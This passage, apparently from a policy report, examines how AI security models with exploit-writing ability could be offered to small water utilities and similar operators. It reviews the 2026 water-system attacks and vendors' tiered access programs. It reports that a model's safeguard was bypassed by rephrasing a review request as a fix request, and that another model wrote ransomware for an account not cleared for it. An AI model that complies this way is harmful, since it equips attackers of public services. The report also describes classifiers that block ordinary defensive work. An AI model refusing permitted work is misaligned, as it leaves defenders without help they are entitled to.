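# Deploying dual-use security models to operators with little security staff

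## Who the small operators are and how they get attacked

A *small operator* is an organization that runs systems people depend on but has little or no security staff. Typical examples are water utilities, small hospitals, schools, town governments and community banks. A dual-use security model is an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws, which makes it useful to both defenders and attackers. An organization with a security team can check what such a model reports, decide which problems matter and fix them, but a small operator usually can't.

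In an open letter covered in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies urged technology firms to make AI-powered defense usable for operators of critical infrastructure. They warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, but did not commit to a deadline or a specific investment. Whether AI models would help small operators, and which safeguards the models should come with, depends first on how attackers get into those operators' systems.

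A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a defect in software or hardware that an attacker can use. A *misconfiguration* is a weakness in how someone set up a product, such as a factory password that nobody changed. An *exploit* is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability to break in or cause harm. *Operational technology* (OT) means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. A *programmable logic controller* (PLC) is a small industrial computer that runs a stored program to switch such equipment on and off.

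Flaws and misconfigurations can overlap. According to the government advisory *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), attackers got into Unitronics controllers at US water facilities in 2023 through default passwords, and the default password then received its own entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. The distinction still matters because a utility can change a password itself but has to wait for the manufacturer to fix a flaw.

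### Staff, money and equipment

McLaughlin (2026) reported for NPR in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that the United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater treatment systems. Many are tiny. Cavendish, Vermont, has two operators for its water and wastewater systems combined, and one of them, Chris Hughes, described himself as "the only door" between the Iranians and the town's water. WaterISAC, the group that shares threat intelligence with the sector, has about 400 members.

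Small operators are also short of money. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote after the attacks of July 2026 that many small towns have no dedicated cybersecurity staff. She asked Congress for at least $3 billion in new grants to states and localities, some of it to replace aging controls in water plants, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). During the Biden administration, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to require basic security measures of water utilities, but it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups sued (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*). A new group is offering free cybersecurity support to water utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity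 help*).

Patrick Gillespie of GuidePoint Security told McLaughlin that the industrial technology in these plants is "decades old." Operators cannot update it whenever they want, because the manufacturer has to certify each fix and the plant may have to stop. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association has kept remote-monitoring technology out of his system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise.

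These accounts come from officials, operators and vendors, not surveys, and they cover water utilities far better than schools or banks. On hospitals, the Associated Press article *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) says more broadly that healthcare facilities, like local water plants, often lack the money and expertise to install patches.

### What current models can do

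*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, September 2026) covers tests in which Anthropic's model Claude helped develop attack strategies against PLCs of a kind that water utilities use. This is the result closest to a water plant. The record is longer for ordinary software, and *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, collects the main figures. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed in April 2026, produced working exploits for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine 181 times in several hundred attempts, compared with two for its predecessor. On CVE-Bench, a test built from real critical vulnerabilities, the best AI agents at first exploited 13% of the targets. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Both companies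 have since built stronger models, so these figures understate what their current models can do.

The largest laboratories are not the only ones that can find software flaws with AI. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that the security company Aisle, which combines its own models with open ones, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in the widely used program Curl, where Mythos Preview found one. But CERT-EU pointed out that models can report flaws that do not exist or misjudge how serious a flaw is, and defenders have to sort through these errors, while an attacker needs only one exploit that works. Anyone can also read the source code of Firefox and Curl, which makes them a different sort of target from a pump controller behind a forgotten modem. The events of July 2026 show how attackers reached such controllers.

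### The July 2026 attacks on water systems

On Monday, July 27, 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the treatment plant was not working. Attackers had shut down the controls of the well and the plant, leaving the city with only the water in its tower. Officials asked residents to use less water for a few hours. According to ASIS International, crews isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. According to McLaughlin, the recovery took a couple of hours and involved switching the pump to manual control. Residents never lost service, because the tower usually holds enough water for two days.

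Braham was one of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota where investigators confirmed malicious activity that week. The state's IT agency told Stengle and Tucker that it counted such systems as "impacted", but that not every one of these communities had its service disrupted. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, cut them off from the cellular network and ran them by hand. Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency. Outside Minnesota, Clayton County in Georgia told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed in the night, and Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, all of which kept operating safely.

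The method required little skill. A controller at a remote pump or tank often has a cellular modem so that staff can check on it without driving out. If the modem passes traffic from the internet straight to the controller, anyone who finds the address can connect. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reported that many of the controllers had no firewall or gateway in between. According to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (FBI and EPA, July 30, 2026), the attackers then turned on password protection and set their own password, which locked the operators out. They also changed the device's IP address, its number on the network, so the utility could no longer monitor the controller and in some cases lost control of the equipment. The attackers had to turn the password protection on, which implies that some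 controllers had no password.

The devices in the FBI's reports were Rockwell Automation's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. At least one organization found that someone had altered the stored programs at several of its sites. Victims reported flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. The FBI and EPA also noticed that several victims had similar network setups supplied by third parties, so an attacker who learned how one installer sets up networks could use that knowledge against the installer's other customers.

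In August, CISA reported malicious activity during July against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector, in at least 12 states. The activity most commonly came through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem. The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) turned this into more than 100 utilities, but CISA counted systems, and one utility can own several. CISA also judged that none of the attacks caused significant disruption. That is fair on a national scale, but CISA's own July alert, as summarized in WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026), mentions boil-water notices and utilities forced into sustained manual operation.

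The official advice was short and mostly inexpensive to follow. Utilities should disconnect the controller from the internet, route any remote access through a protected gateway, replace default passwords, and allow connections only from known machines. They should also keep a clean backup of the controller's program, so that the installer doesn't hold the only copy. The FBI and EPA added that operators should turn the controller's key switch to "run", which blocks changes to the program, and practice running the plant by hand. The CISA alert noted that operators, vendors or installers had put in some of the modems without documenting them, and that routine scans may miss them. Utilities of every size had this problem, including some with mature security programs.

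### Who did it, and what part AI played

Iran was the immediate suspect. Five days before the Braham outage, US agencies had updated a warning that Iranian-affiliated actors were exploiting PLCs in American infrastructure, and the two countries were at war. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told the Associated Press that researchers would be right to treat the attacks as Iranian until proven otherwise. But the public evidence was thin. DiMolfetta (2026) obtained a memo to the water industry that mentioned Iran but offered no direct evidence tying it to Minnesota (*CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*). President Trump blamed "incompetence" instead, even as US authorities considered Tehran the likely source (Combs, 2026, *Trump blames 'incompetence', not Iran, for Minnesota water system hack*). By August 12 the government had not officially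 named anyone, though an unnamed expert told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the activity to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

On November 30 the security company Palo Alto Networks published research on CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the 2023 Unitronics attacks. US agencies have tied the group to the Revolutionary Guard. According to IntelFusions' summary of the research, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group spent 18 months building up more than 65 rented servers loaded with commercial engineering software, and it needed no custom malware because the controllers were reachable from the internet. Geller wrote on December 4, in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (2026), that the group had opened a new campaign in the US and Britain and had moved from defacing screens to sabotaging computers used for safety processes. These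 reports link the group to tampering at American water utilities, but they do not by themselves prove that the same people changed the passwords in Braham. As of July, Minnesota's investigators had not determined whether one culprit was behind all the incidents in the state.

On August 19, five US agencies warned in the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that unnamed actors were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers. The scripts are written in Python and use snap7, a free software library that implements the controllers' own protocol, so they can read and change a controller's memory while appearing to be a monitoring tool. The agencies judged the activity to be reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption.

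Press accounts soon linked the scripts in the August advisory to the July outages, but the agencies did not. Axios, for instance, wrote of an attack on US water systems with an apparently AI-generated script. The July notice covers Rockwell devices and does not mention AI, while the August advisory covers Siemens devices and does not attribute any outage to the scripts. The advisory's technical section also does not explain how the agencies recognized the scripts as AI-generated. The agencies have therefore reported AI-assisted preparation for attacks on water utilities, but not AI use in the July attacks.

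### Would finding unknown flaws have helped?

In July, the attackers connected to devices that anyone could reach and used functions the manufacturer had built in, so they didn't need undiscovered defects. A model that searched the controllers' internal software for such defects might have found many while the modem stayed open to anyone. Several well-known attacks on infrastructure worked in a similar way.

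| Attack | Flaw in a product | Misconfiguration | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 and 2016 | BlackEnergy malware used Windows flaws | Weak separation of networks; remote-access tools in the control system | Both, mostly misconfiguration |
| Dragonfly 2.0, 2015–2018 | Flaws in the software of less secure suppliers | No second sign-in step on some systems | Both, mostly misconfiguration |
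| Triton, 2017 | None of importance for getting in | Safety system reachable from the office network; weakly secured workstation | Misconfiguration |
| Israeli water systems, 2020 | None of importance | Remote management pages open to the internet, with weak sign-in | Misconfiguration |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | None of importance | No second sign-in step for remote access | Misconfiguration |

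Schneider Electric, which made the safety controllers, disclosed in 2018 that the Triton malware also used a previously unknown flaw in them, though the attackers had to reach the controllers first. Five chosen cases cannot establish a rate, and most of the victims were much larger than a town utility. Still, the pattern matches the 2023 Unitronics attacks and those of July 2026, where the victims included very small utilities.

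Flaws matter more on the office side of a small organization, where the email and billing systems run. Axios cites Verizon's 2026 breach report, in which at least one in five incidents hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and about a quarter of those involved an attacker exploiting a vulnerability. The flaws in the August advisory on Siemens controllers were already known, so an operator needs an inventory and a patch to address them and doesn't need to discover new flaws. Unknown flaws in a controller are mainly the manufacturer's responsibility, because one fix from the manufacturer can reach every customer.

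A capable model could help a small operator with the more modest task of searching network records and device settings for exposed equipment and unchanged passwords. If a device doesn't appear in any record or scan, such as a modem in a pump house, someone has to find it in person.

### Whether basic measures are enough

In June 2026, when access to the most advanced models was uncertain even for large companies, Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC told Axios that organizations should concentrate on the fundamentals, such as controlling who can sign in to what and keeping up with known flaws, whether or not they could get the newest model. Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud, added that cheaper existing models already find plenty of bugs. In an April 2026 notice, EPA similarly wrote that the improvements water systems need are often changes of procedure rather than expensive upgrades,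 and so are within reach of systems with limited technical resources.

A counterargument is that AI is removing the obscurity that has long protected small utilities. Their equipment was unusual, and learning to attack it took more effort than a small town was worth. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it. The five agencies wrote in August that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to produce working attack scripts for industrial equipment. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial systems, told Greig (2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*) that the barrier used to be expertise and is now time. If an attack takes almost no effort to prepare, attackers have reason to target even a town of 1,700.

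This argument seems right about who will be attacked and how soon, but it is much less persuasive as a case against basic measures. A script sent over the internet can't reach a controller that has no route from the internet, whether a person or an AI wrote the script. The experts Sabin interviewed likewise said that AI speeds up the exploitation of existing weaknesses but does not fundamentally change how hackers get in.

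Many operators do not carry out basic security measures. Default passwords on exposed controllers let attackers into American water facilities in 2023. Nearly three years and several federal warnings later, attackers were again going after devices with default passwords on the open internet. John Gallagher of the security firm Viakoo told Sabin that guidance and advisories alone will not keep pace with attackers, and these repeated attacks support his view. Some measures are also harder than they sound. CyberAv3ngers probably connected with ordinary engineering software, so its traffic could look like a technician's, and a plant with one operator has nobody watching for the difference. On this evidence, small operators need someone to find the modem, change the password and confirm that the pump still runs afterward more than they need a list of undiscovered flaws, so a model is worth having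 to the extent that it helps with that work.

### An invented utility

From here on, this report uses an invented town water utility to make the difficulties easier to follow. The utility has one plant operator, a part-time IT contractor, and twenty-year-old control equipment. One of its programmable logic controllers (PLCs) runs a well pump on the edge of town. An installer once added a cellular modem to that controller, and nobody recorded it.

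Suppose the utility gets access to a dual-use security model and the operator asks it what is wrong with the network. The model returns forty *findings*, each reporting a weakness in a particular system. Some are probably false, and neither the operator nor the contractor knows how to do *validation*, which means testing whether a finding is real on the system concerned. If the operator asks the model for help with the test, the reply may be blocked by a *classifier*, a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Verified users can sometimes get *reduced-refusal access*, a setting in which the model declines fewer security requests. If the operator has this access, anyone who steals the operator's password gets it too, unless signing in also requires a *hardware security key*, a physical device that a fake login page cannot copy.

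Even when a finding is correct, the *remediation lag*, the time between learning of a weakness and removing it, may be long on equipment this old. The utility then needs a *compensating control*, a measure that reduces the danger while the flaw remains, such as disconnecting the well pump's controller from the internet. The operator would have to do that without cutting off the town's water. Alternatively, the town could pay a *managed security provider*, an outside company that watches and protects many customers' systems, to run the model.

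## Who gets access to the models, and on what terms

AI companies release their strongest security capabilities in stages, starting with customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. The policy idea behind this practice is *differential access*, which means shaping who can use a model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) trace the term to a report they published in 2025.

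### Promote, manage or deny

Under the framework, an AI developer has three options. It can *promote access* by opening a model to everyone, or by encouraging selected defenders to adopt it through early access and subsidies. Promoting access suits a model with modest abilities. The developer can instead *manage access* by verifying customers and giving different groups different levels of capability. For the most dangerous models, such as one that could give a criminal gang the abilities of a state, it can *deny by default*, shutting out everyone except a few chosen defenders.

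A developer decides on access by rating the model and then the defender. The framework suggests rating the model on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another is rated 5. The developer then rates the defender's *maturity*, meaning how secure the organization already is and how readily it can start using a new tool, and its *criticality*, meaning how much depends on its systems. Microsoft rates high on both, while a skilled independent researcher rates high on maturity but not on criticality.

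Small operators such as water utilities are critical but lack mature security. The framework gives them high priority for access, but it also strongly advises developers to give advanced capabilities only to organizations that meet a baseline. That baseline may include a moderate standard of security, procedures for monitoring how staff use the model, and a record of resolving security incidents. The example utility would probably meet none of these requirements.

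The framework mostly deals with operators' lack of security staff by giving the tools to the companies that serve them. Developers would equip manufacturers, network security companies and managed security providers, which have staff who can handle the tools. For the near term, the framework recommends work on misconfigurations, such as using AI to list the devices on a network and spot connections that should not exist.

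Ee and Kraprayoon argue that access programs provide time but not, by themselves, the capacity to use it. They call hospitals, utilities and port authorities "trailing-edge organizations", which run old systems, underinvest in security and compete for staff with richer employers such as banks. Governments would have to decide which of these to help first, pay for turning general models into tools that work in a pump station or a ward, and send engineers to install them. The time is limited because models anyone can download and run have tended to trail the leading ones by about eight months. They argue from an analogy with Covid-19 vaccines, not from the experience of utilities that have tried the models. Their main claim can be checked against the companies' terms of access, which show how much skill an applicant needs.

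### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak program gives verified defenders model access with fewer refusals. Anyone can use the company's general-purpose models without joining, with the standard safeguards, to review code, write patches and think through likely threats. Two higher levels of access require approval.

Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, such as sorting vulnerabilities by urgency, responding to an incident, analyzing malware and checking that a patch works. OpenAI recommends it as the starting point for most security teams. Daybreak Red is for writing exploits and for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in). It adds models that OpenAI has specialized for security work. Only organizations can apply for Daybreak Red.

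The levels also differ in which models they cover:

| Model | Standard use | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
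| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

A Blue customer therefore has to choose between a newer model with standard safeguards and an older one that refuses less. OpenAI says it is working to extend Astra's reduced refusals to Blue customers.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how an organization applies for access. The organization first fills out an intake form. Persona, an identity-checking company, then emails the organization's contact to verify the business, and OpenAI runs its own checks before deciding which level of access to grant. Reviewers may ask about the applicant's cybersecurity capabilities and planned defensive work. They also weigh its "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favors a software company over a utility whose security protects only its own customers.

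The Daybreak settings are off by default, so approval alone does not change how the model behaves. An administrator has to turn Daybreak on for particular users, or for a particular project if the organization's own software calls the model. People who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with a ChatGPT account must then turn on a second setting before making a request. Before the first task, the organization names a *workflow runner*, who operates the model, and a *reviewer*, who checks the work. OpenAI advises keeping the first task narrow and keeping people involved in serious findings and fixes.

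Leaving expanded access off is a good default for people who cannot judge the model's output. A billing clerk who opens ChatGPT at the utility gets the standard safeguards unless someone has deliberately changed the settings. The case for this default rests on common sense rather than a measured effect, but it causes little delay because an approved user can turn the access on within minutes.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

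In October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program replaced its single level of access with three tiers. All three, including the lowest, cover the company's recent Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models.

*Defense Access* covers incident response, malware analysis, and sorting and validating vulnerabilities. Organizations and individuals can apply, and Anthropic says this tier suits most operators of critical infrastructure. *Red Team Access* is for organizations whose testers break into systems with permission, and it allows up to 75 users. *Specialized Access* allows up to 25 users and covers testing of the most sensitive systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government, and running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Anthropic prohibits physical damage, denial-of-service attacks and mass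 destruction of data in every tier.

Each applicant must attest to certain security controls, which means declaring that it has them:

- For Defense Access, the organization needs multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). It must also replace its API keys, the credentials that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the second proof must be one that a fake login page cannot capture, and Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys.
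- For Red Team Access, the organization already needs the stronger form of sign-in. It also needs accounts on its own email domain, devices under its control, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff.
- For Specialized Access, it needs all of this plus single sign-on and centrally managed devices with malware protection.

An organization's declaration that a control works is weak evidence, particularly if no one there can check it. Anthropic verifies some settings itself. In Claude Console, its service for developers, a workspace stays inactive until it meets the tier's requirements.

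Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for rejecting an applicant, including work that is not mainly defensive, an identity Anthropic cannot confirm, and a high risk that someone will divert the capabilities. These reasons should not rule out a town utility.

Once an organization is approved, its subscription determines who gets access. On an Enterprise plan or in Claude Console, an administrator has to assign access to particular roles or workspaces. On a Team plan, every user gets it automatically, and the organization cannot limit it to some of them. Small organizations seem more likely to buy the Team plan than the Enterprise one, so the customers least able to supervise the model may also have the least control over who gets this access. Anthropic could fix this by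 letting Team customers name the one or two people who need reduced refusals and keeping the standard safeguards for everyone else.

Anthropic has also tried a more cautious route. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users direct a model freely, and that a user who receives only a finished product, such as a patch or an alert, has much less opportunity for misuse. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, before offering the model more widely to verified defenders.

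A small operator using a narrow tool also wouldn't have to know what to ask. But Claude Security is for Enterprise customers with source code to scan, and a water utility generally has none because it runs other companies' software. A person also still has to approve every patch.

### Google's Fairwind Program

*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced Google's equivalent, the Fairwind Program, on September 2. The program gives approved partners Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model, inside CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs flaws in code. Google gives priority to governments, critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. Its examples of infrastructure are healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance, with no mention of water.

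Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* allows only an organization's internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams to use the model, so an organization without such a team cannot use it. The organization must track how its teams use the model, and Google also checks the applicant's security history.

| | OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Anthropic, Defense Access | Google, Fairwind |
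|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations and individuals | Organizations, through a Google Cloud account team |
| Who may use it | Approved internal users | On a Team plan, every user; on larger plans, those an administrator chooses | Internal security teams only |
| Checks on the applicant | Business or identity verification, then a suitability review | Business or identity verification, then declared security controls | Background check on the organization |
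| Sign-in | Hardware key for individuals; separate rules for organizations | Multi-factor; phishing-resistant from December 15, 2026 | Phishing-resistant multi-factor |
| After approval | Off until an administrator turns it on | Automatic on smaller plans; assigned on larger ones | Not published |
| Target for a decision | Not published | Two days | "As soon as we can" |

Google does more for small operators through its charitable arm. Flynn says Google.org has put $36 million into 35 cyber clinics, which have given free, hands-on help to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities in the United States. The clinics supply people, though they reach only a small fraction of the organizations that need help. None of the access programs makes having fewer staff a condition of access.

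### The example utility applies

Suppose the invented utility is a department of the town government and applies for Daybreak Blue. It should be approved once it is verified, because OpenAI promised in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) to approve every verified government entity for Blue, including state, local and tribal ones. The difficulties come in the steps before and after approval.

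| Step | What happens at the utility | Presumes missing staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe security capabilities and planned defensive work | The operator can describe the plant but has no security program to report | Yes |
| Verify the organization | The town clerk supplies the records | No |
| Confirm the approved users, models and workspace | The contractor does it on the next working day | No |
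| Turn on Blue for selected users | The contractor follows the instructions and waits about ten minutes | No |
| Test that the access works | Somebody has to run a security test and interpret the answer | Yes |
| Name a runner and a reviewer | The operator can run the model, but nobody can review its findings | Yes |
| Pick a narrow first task | OpenAI suggests a code repository or a security alert, and the utility has neither | Yes |

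The test in the fifth step is a poor fit for this user. In OpenAI's sample request, the user has the model write and document a proof-of-concept exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The exploit stays on the user's own machine. A security engineer would find this routine, but a plant operator's first exercise would be to make an exploit, with no way to tell whether it worked. If the model refuses, the cause could be a wrong setting, the wrong model or a request that OpenAI does not allow at that level. An on-screen message showing the active level would be more informative and carry no risk.

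The requirement to name a reviewer is the best safeguard in the process, but it is also the one the utility can meet only on paper. OpenAI's guide sets no qualifications for the role, so the utility could name the contractor. The contractor might notice that a finding refers to a computer the town no longer owns, but could not judge whether a reported flaw in a controller is real. If the form accepted a reviewer from outside, such as a state agency or a neighboring utility, the utility could name someone able to make that judgment.

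The contractor's status is also unclear. OpenAI limits Daybreak to an organization's authorized team and bars its use for outside customers, but a contractor who looks after several towns is somewhere between an employee and a service provider.

Anthropic's application process would be shorter. The town would verify its identity, declare its sign-in controls, describe its security work and probably hear back within days. If it had a Team plan, nobody would have to configure anything. This would save administrative work, but the town would need just as much judgment. On balance, OpenAI's extra steps are worth keeping for small operators, provided someone helps them with the steps that need expertise.

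The utility may not need to apply for special access at first. Its operator could start by asking a standard model to explain a controller's settings or turn the July advisories into a checklist for the pump house. It is sensible for such a customer to apply only when a refusal blocks a specific task and someone is available to review the result.

### The $1 billion subsidy

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), announced on September 3, commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships, starting in the United States. Priority goes to water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, maintainers of open-source software, and other organizations with limited security resources. The list does not name hospitals, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI will also work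 with healthcare defenders.

The money is credit for OpenAI's own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak*, and OpenAI wants customers to use it up within six months, or by about early March 2027. A town could not spend it on a protected gateway for the pump house, a replacement controller or more of the contractor's hours. The federal grants Jen Easterly proposed could cover some of those expenses.

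The full $1 billion would come to less than $7,000 each if it were divided among only the country's roughly 150,000 water and wastewater systems, and it also has to cover banks, governments and software projects. Even so, that much credit could be more than a utility with one operator can use in half a year, because the operator has limited time to act on the models' answers. The training and technical support may matter more than the credit, but OpenAI has not said how the billion is divided between them. It is testing the support in a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat intelligence among public bodies.

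OpenAI's announcement does not say what customers will pay after the six months. Under OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms*, unused credit expires a year after issue unless the company specifies otherwise, and customers cannot transfer it. OpenAI's agreement for government bodies offers Blue at half the standard price through December 31, 2028, so a town-owned utility would still have a discount. A community bank or privately owned water company has no equivalent promise. The short window also encourages organizations to start using the model before they have arranged for someone to check its findings. Credit usable over two or three years would suit small operators better.

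There is little evidence of uptake among these operators. OpenAI said in its September announcement that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces already used Daybreak. It named cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement among them, but did not say how many were utilities, schools or small banks. The figure also predates the subsidy. Google reported more than 650 Fairwind partners but did not break them down by size.

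Other signs point to large users. Participants in OpenAI's second meeting for utility companies came from 40 states and the District of Columbia and together serve more than half the US population, so they cannot all be small-town operators. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from November, reported that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in a month.

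The closest thing to evidence from small operators is OpenAI's account of its response to the July attacks. It offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credit, along with Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI says teams used this support to review code and system settings, validate findings and confirm fixes while water service continued. It did not say how many utilities took part, how large they were or how much of the work its own engineers did. Those details would show whether a plant like Braham's can benefit from access alone, and OpenAI could publish them without naming anyone.

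### Losing access

A customer can also lose a model after getting it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. Fable 5 was broadly available but had dual-use security work blocked, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organizations. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order came after Amazon researchers found that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues but revealed the flaws when asked to fix the code instead.

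About 100 security professionals published an open letter against the order three days later. "This action has taken the best models away from defenders", they wrote, and they argued that no real risk justified it. The signatories included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, and the chief executive of the security company Sophos. Several of them work for companies that sell security products or services, so they had a commercial interest. Their argument about the method is still persuasive, because asking a model to fix code is an ordinary request, and a rule that blocked it would also stop defenders from repairing their software.

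The models became available again on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The 19 days without them would have mattered much more to a utility in the middle of an attack than to one that consulted a model twice a year. The water attacks began less than four weeks after the models returned.

A small operator is more likely to lose access for ordinary administrative reasons. OpenAI required individual Daybreak users to meet new account-security rules by October 1 or lose access, and Anthropic's stricter rules for Defense Access take effect on December 15. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw program access at its discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A security team will have someone who reads notices of such changes, but at the example utility they may go to a contractor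 who comes in twice a month. The operator should therefore keep its device list, backups of the controllers' programs and instructions for running the pumps by hand somewhere that does not depend on the account.

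## What the models refuse, and what a small operator needs instead

An approved operator with a working account can still be refused an answer. AI companies can stop dangerous security requests in two ways. They can train the model to decline, in which case it can explain the problem and offer an alternative. They can also run classifiers alongside the model. A classifier only stops the exchange, and the user then sees a standard notice or an answer from a different model.

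### Blocks, switches and partial answers

Anthropic's publicly available Fable models show most of the possible outcomes when a request is flagged. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current rules. When a classifier flags a request to Fable as offensive security work, the app sends it to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model. Opus has its own safeguards, so the second attempt can fail too.

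When a customer's own software calls the model, fallback stays off until the customer configures it. A blocked request returns the status code for a successful request, together with a stop reason. If the example utility's contractor wrote a script that checked only the status code, it would record the blocked job as done.

A classifier can also cut off an answer partway through. An operator following instructions to move a pump's controller behind a protected gateway might remove the old connection and never see the steps for the new one. Checking the whole procedure before showing the first step would be safer for this kind of user, even if the answer took longer to appear.

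The checks cover everything Fable reads, including uploaded files and search results. An operator could trigger one by uploading a government advisory about attacks on controllers, even if their own message doesn't mention hacking.

### What Anthropic blocks

The July version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides blocked requests into two categories. *Prohibited use* is work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. The ordinary application for verified access does not lift these blocks. *High-risk dual use* is work that also has legitimate defensive purposes, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building attack tools. Anthropic blocks it by default but can lift the block for verified defenders.

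The separation between the categories has failed at least once. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reports that Opus 4.7 wrote ransomware for an account Anthropic had approved only for dual-use work.

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a more detailed list with four categories. The table below adds invented requests that the example utility might make. Their placement is an interpretation of Anthropic's list.

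| Category | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 | Possible request from the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block everything | Write a script that stops the well pump over the network |
| High-risk dual use | Block until there are better ways to limit access to trusted users | Test the pump's controller for weaknesses |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution | Find out which of the town's devices answer from the internet |
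| Benign use | Allow; any block is probably a mistake | Write firewall rules for the modem, or plan for an outage |

Anthropic puts security assessments of PLCs and other industrial controls in the high-risk category, along with exploit development. It reasons that these assessments imitate attacks, so only the tester's identity and authorization separate a legitimate test from a harmful one. That is a good reason to stop a stranger from probing a town's pump, but the same restriction also affects the person who runs the pump. However, most of the work this operator needs is in the benign category, which includes patching, firewall setup, log analysis and incident response.

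These categories describe what Anthropic intends, but it deliberately makes the classifiers stricter. They block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer disguised attacks get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a *safety margin* and says Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

### How often models refuse defenders

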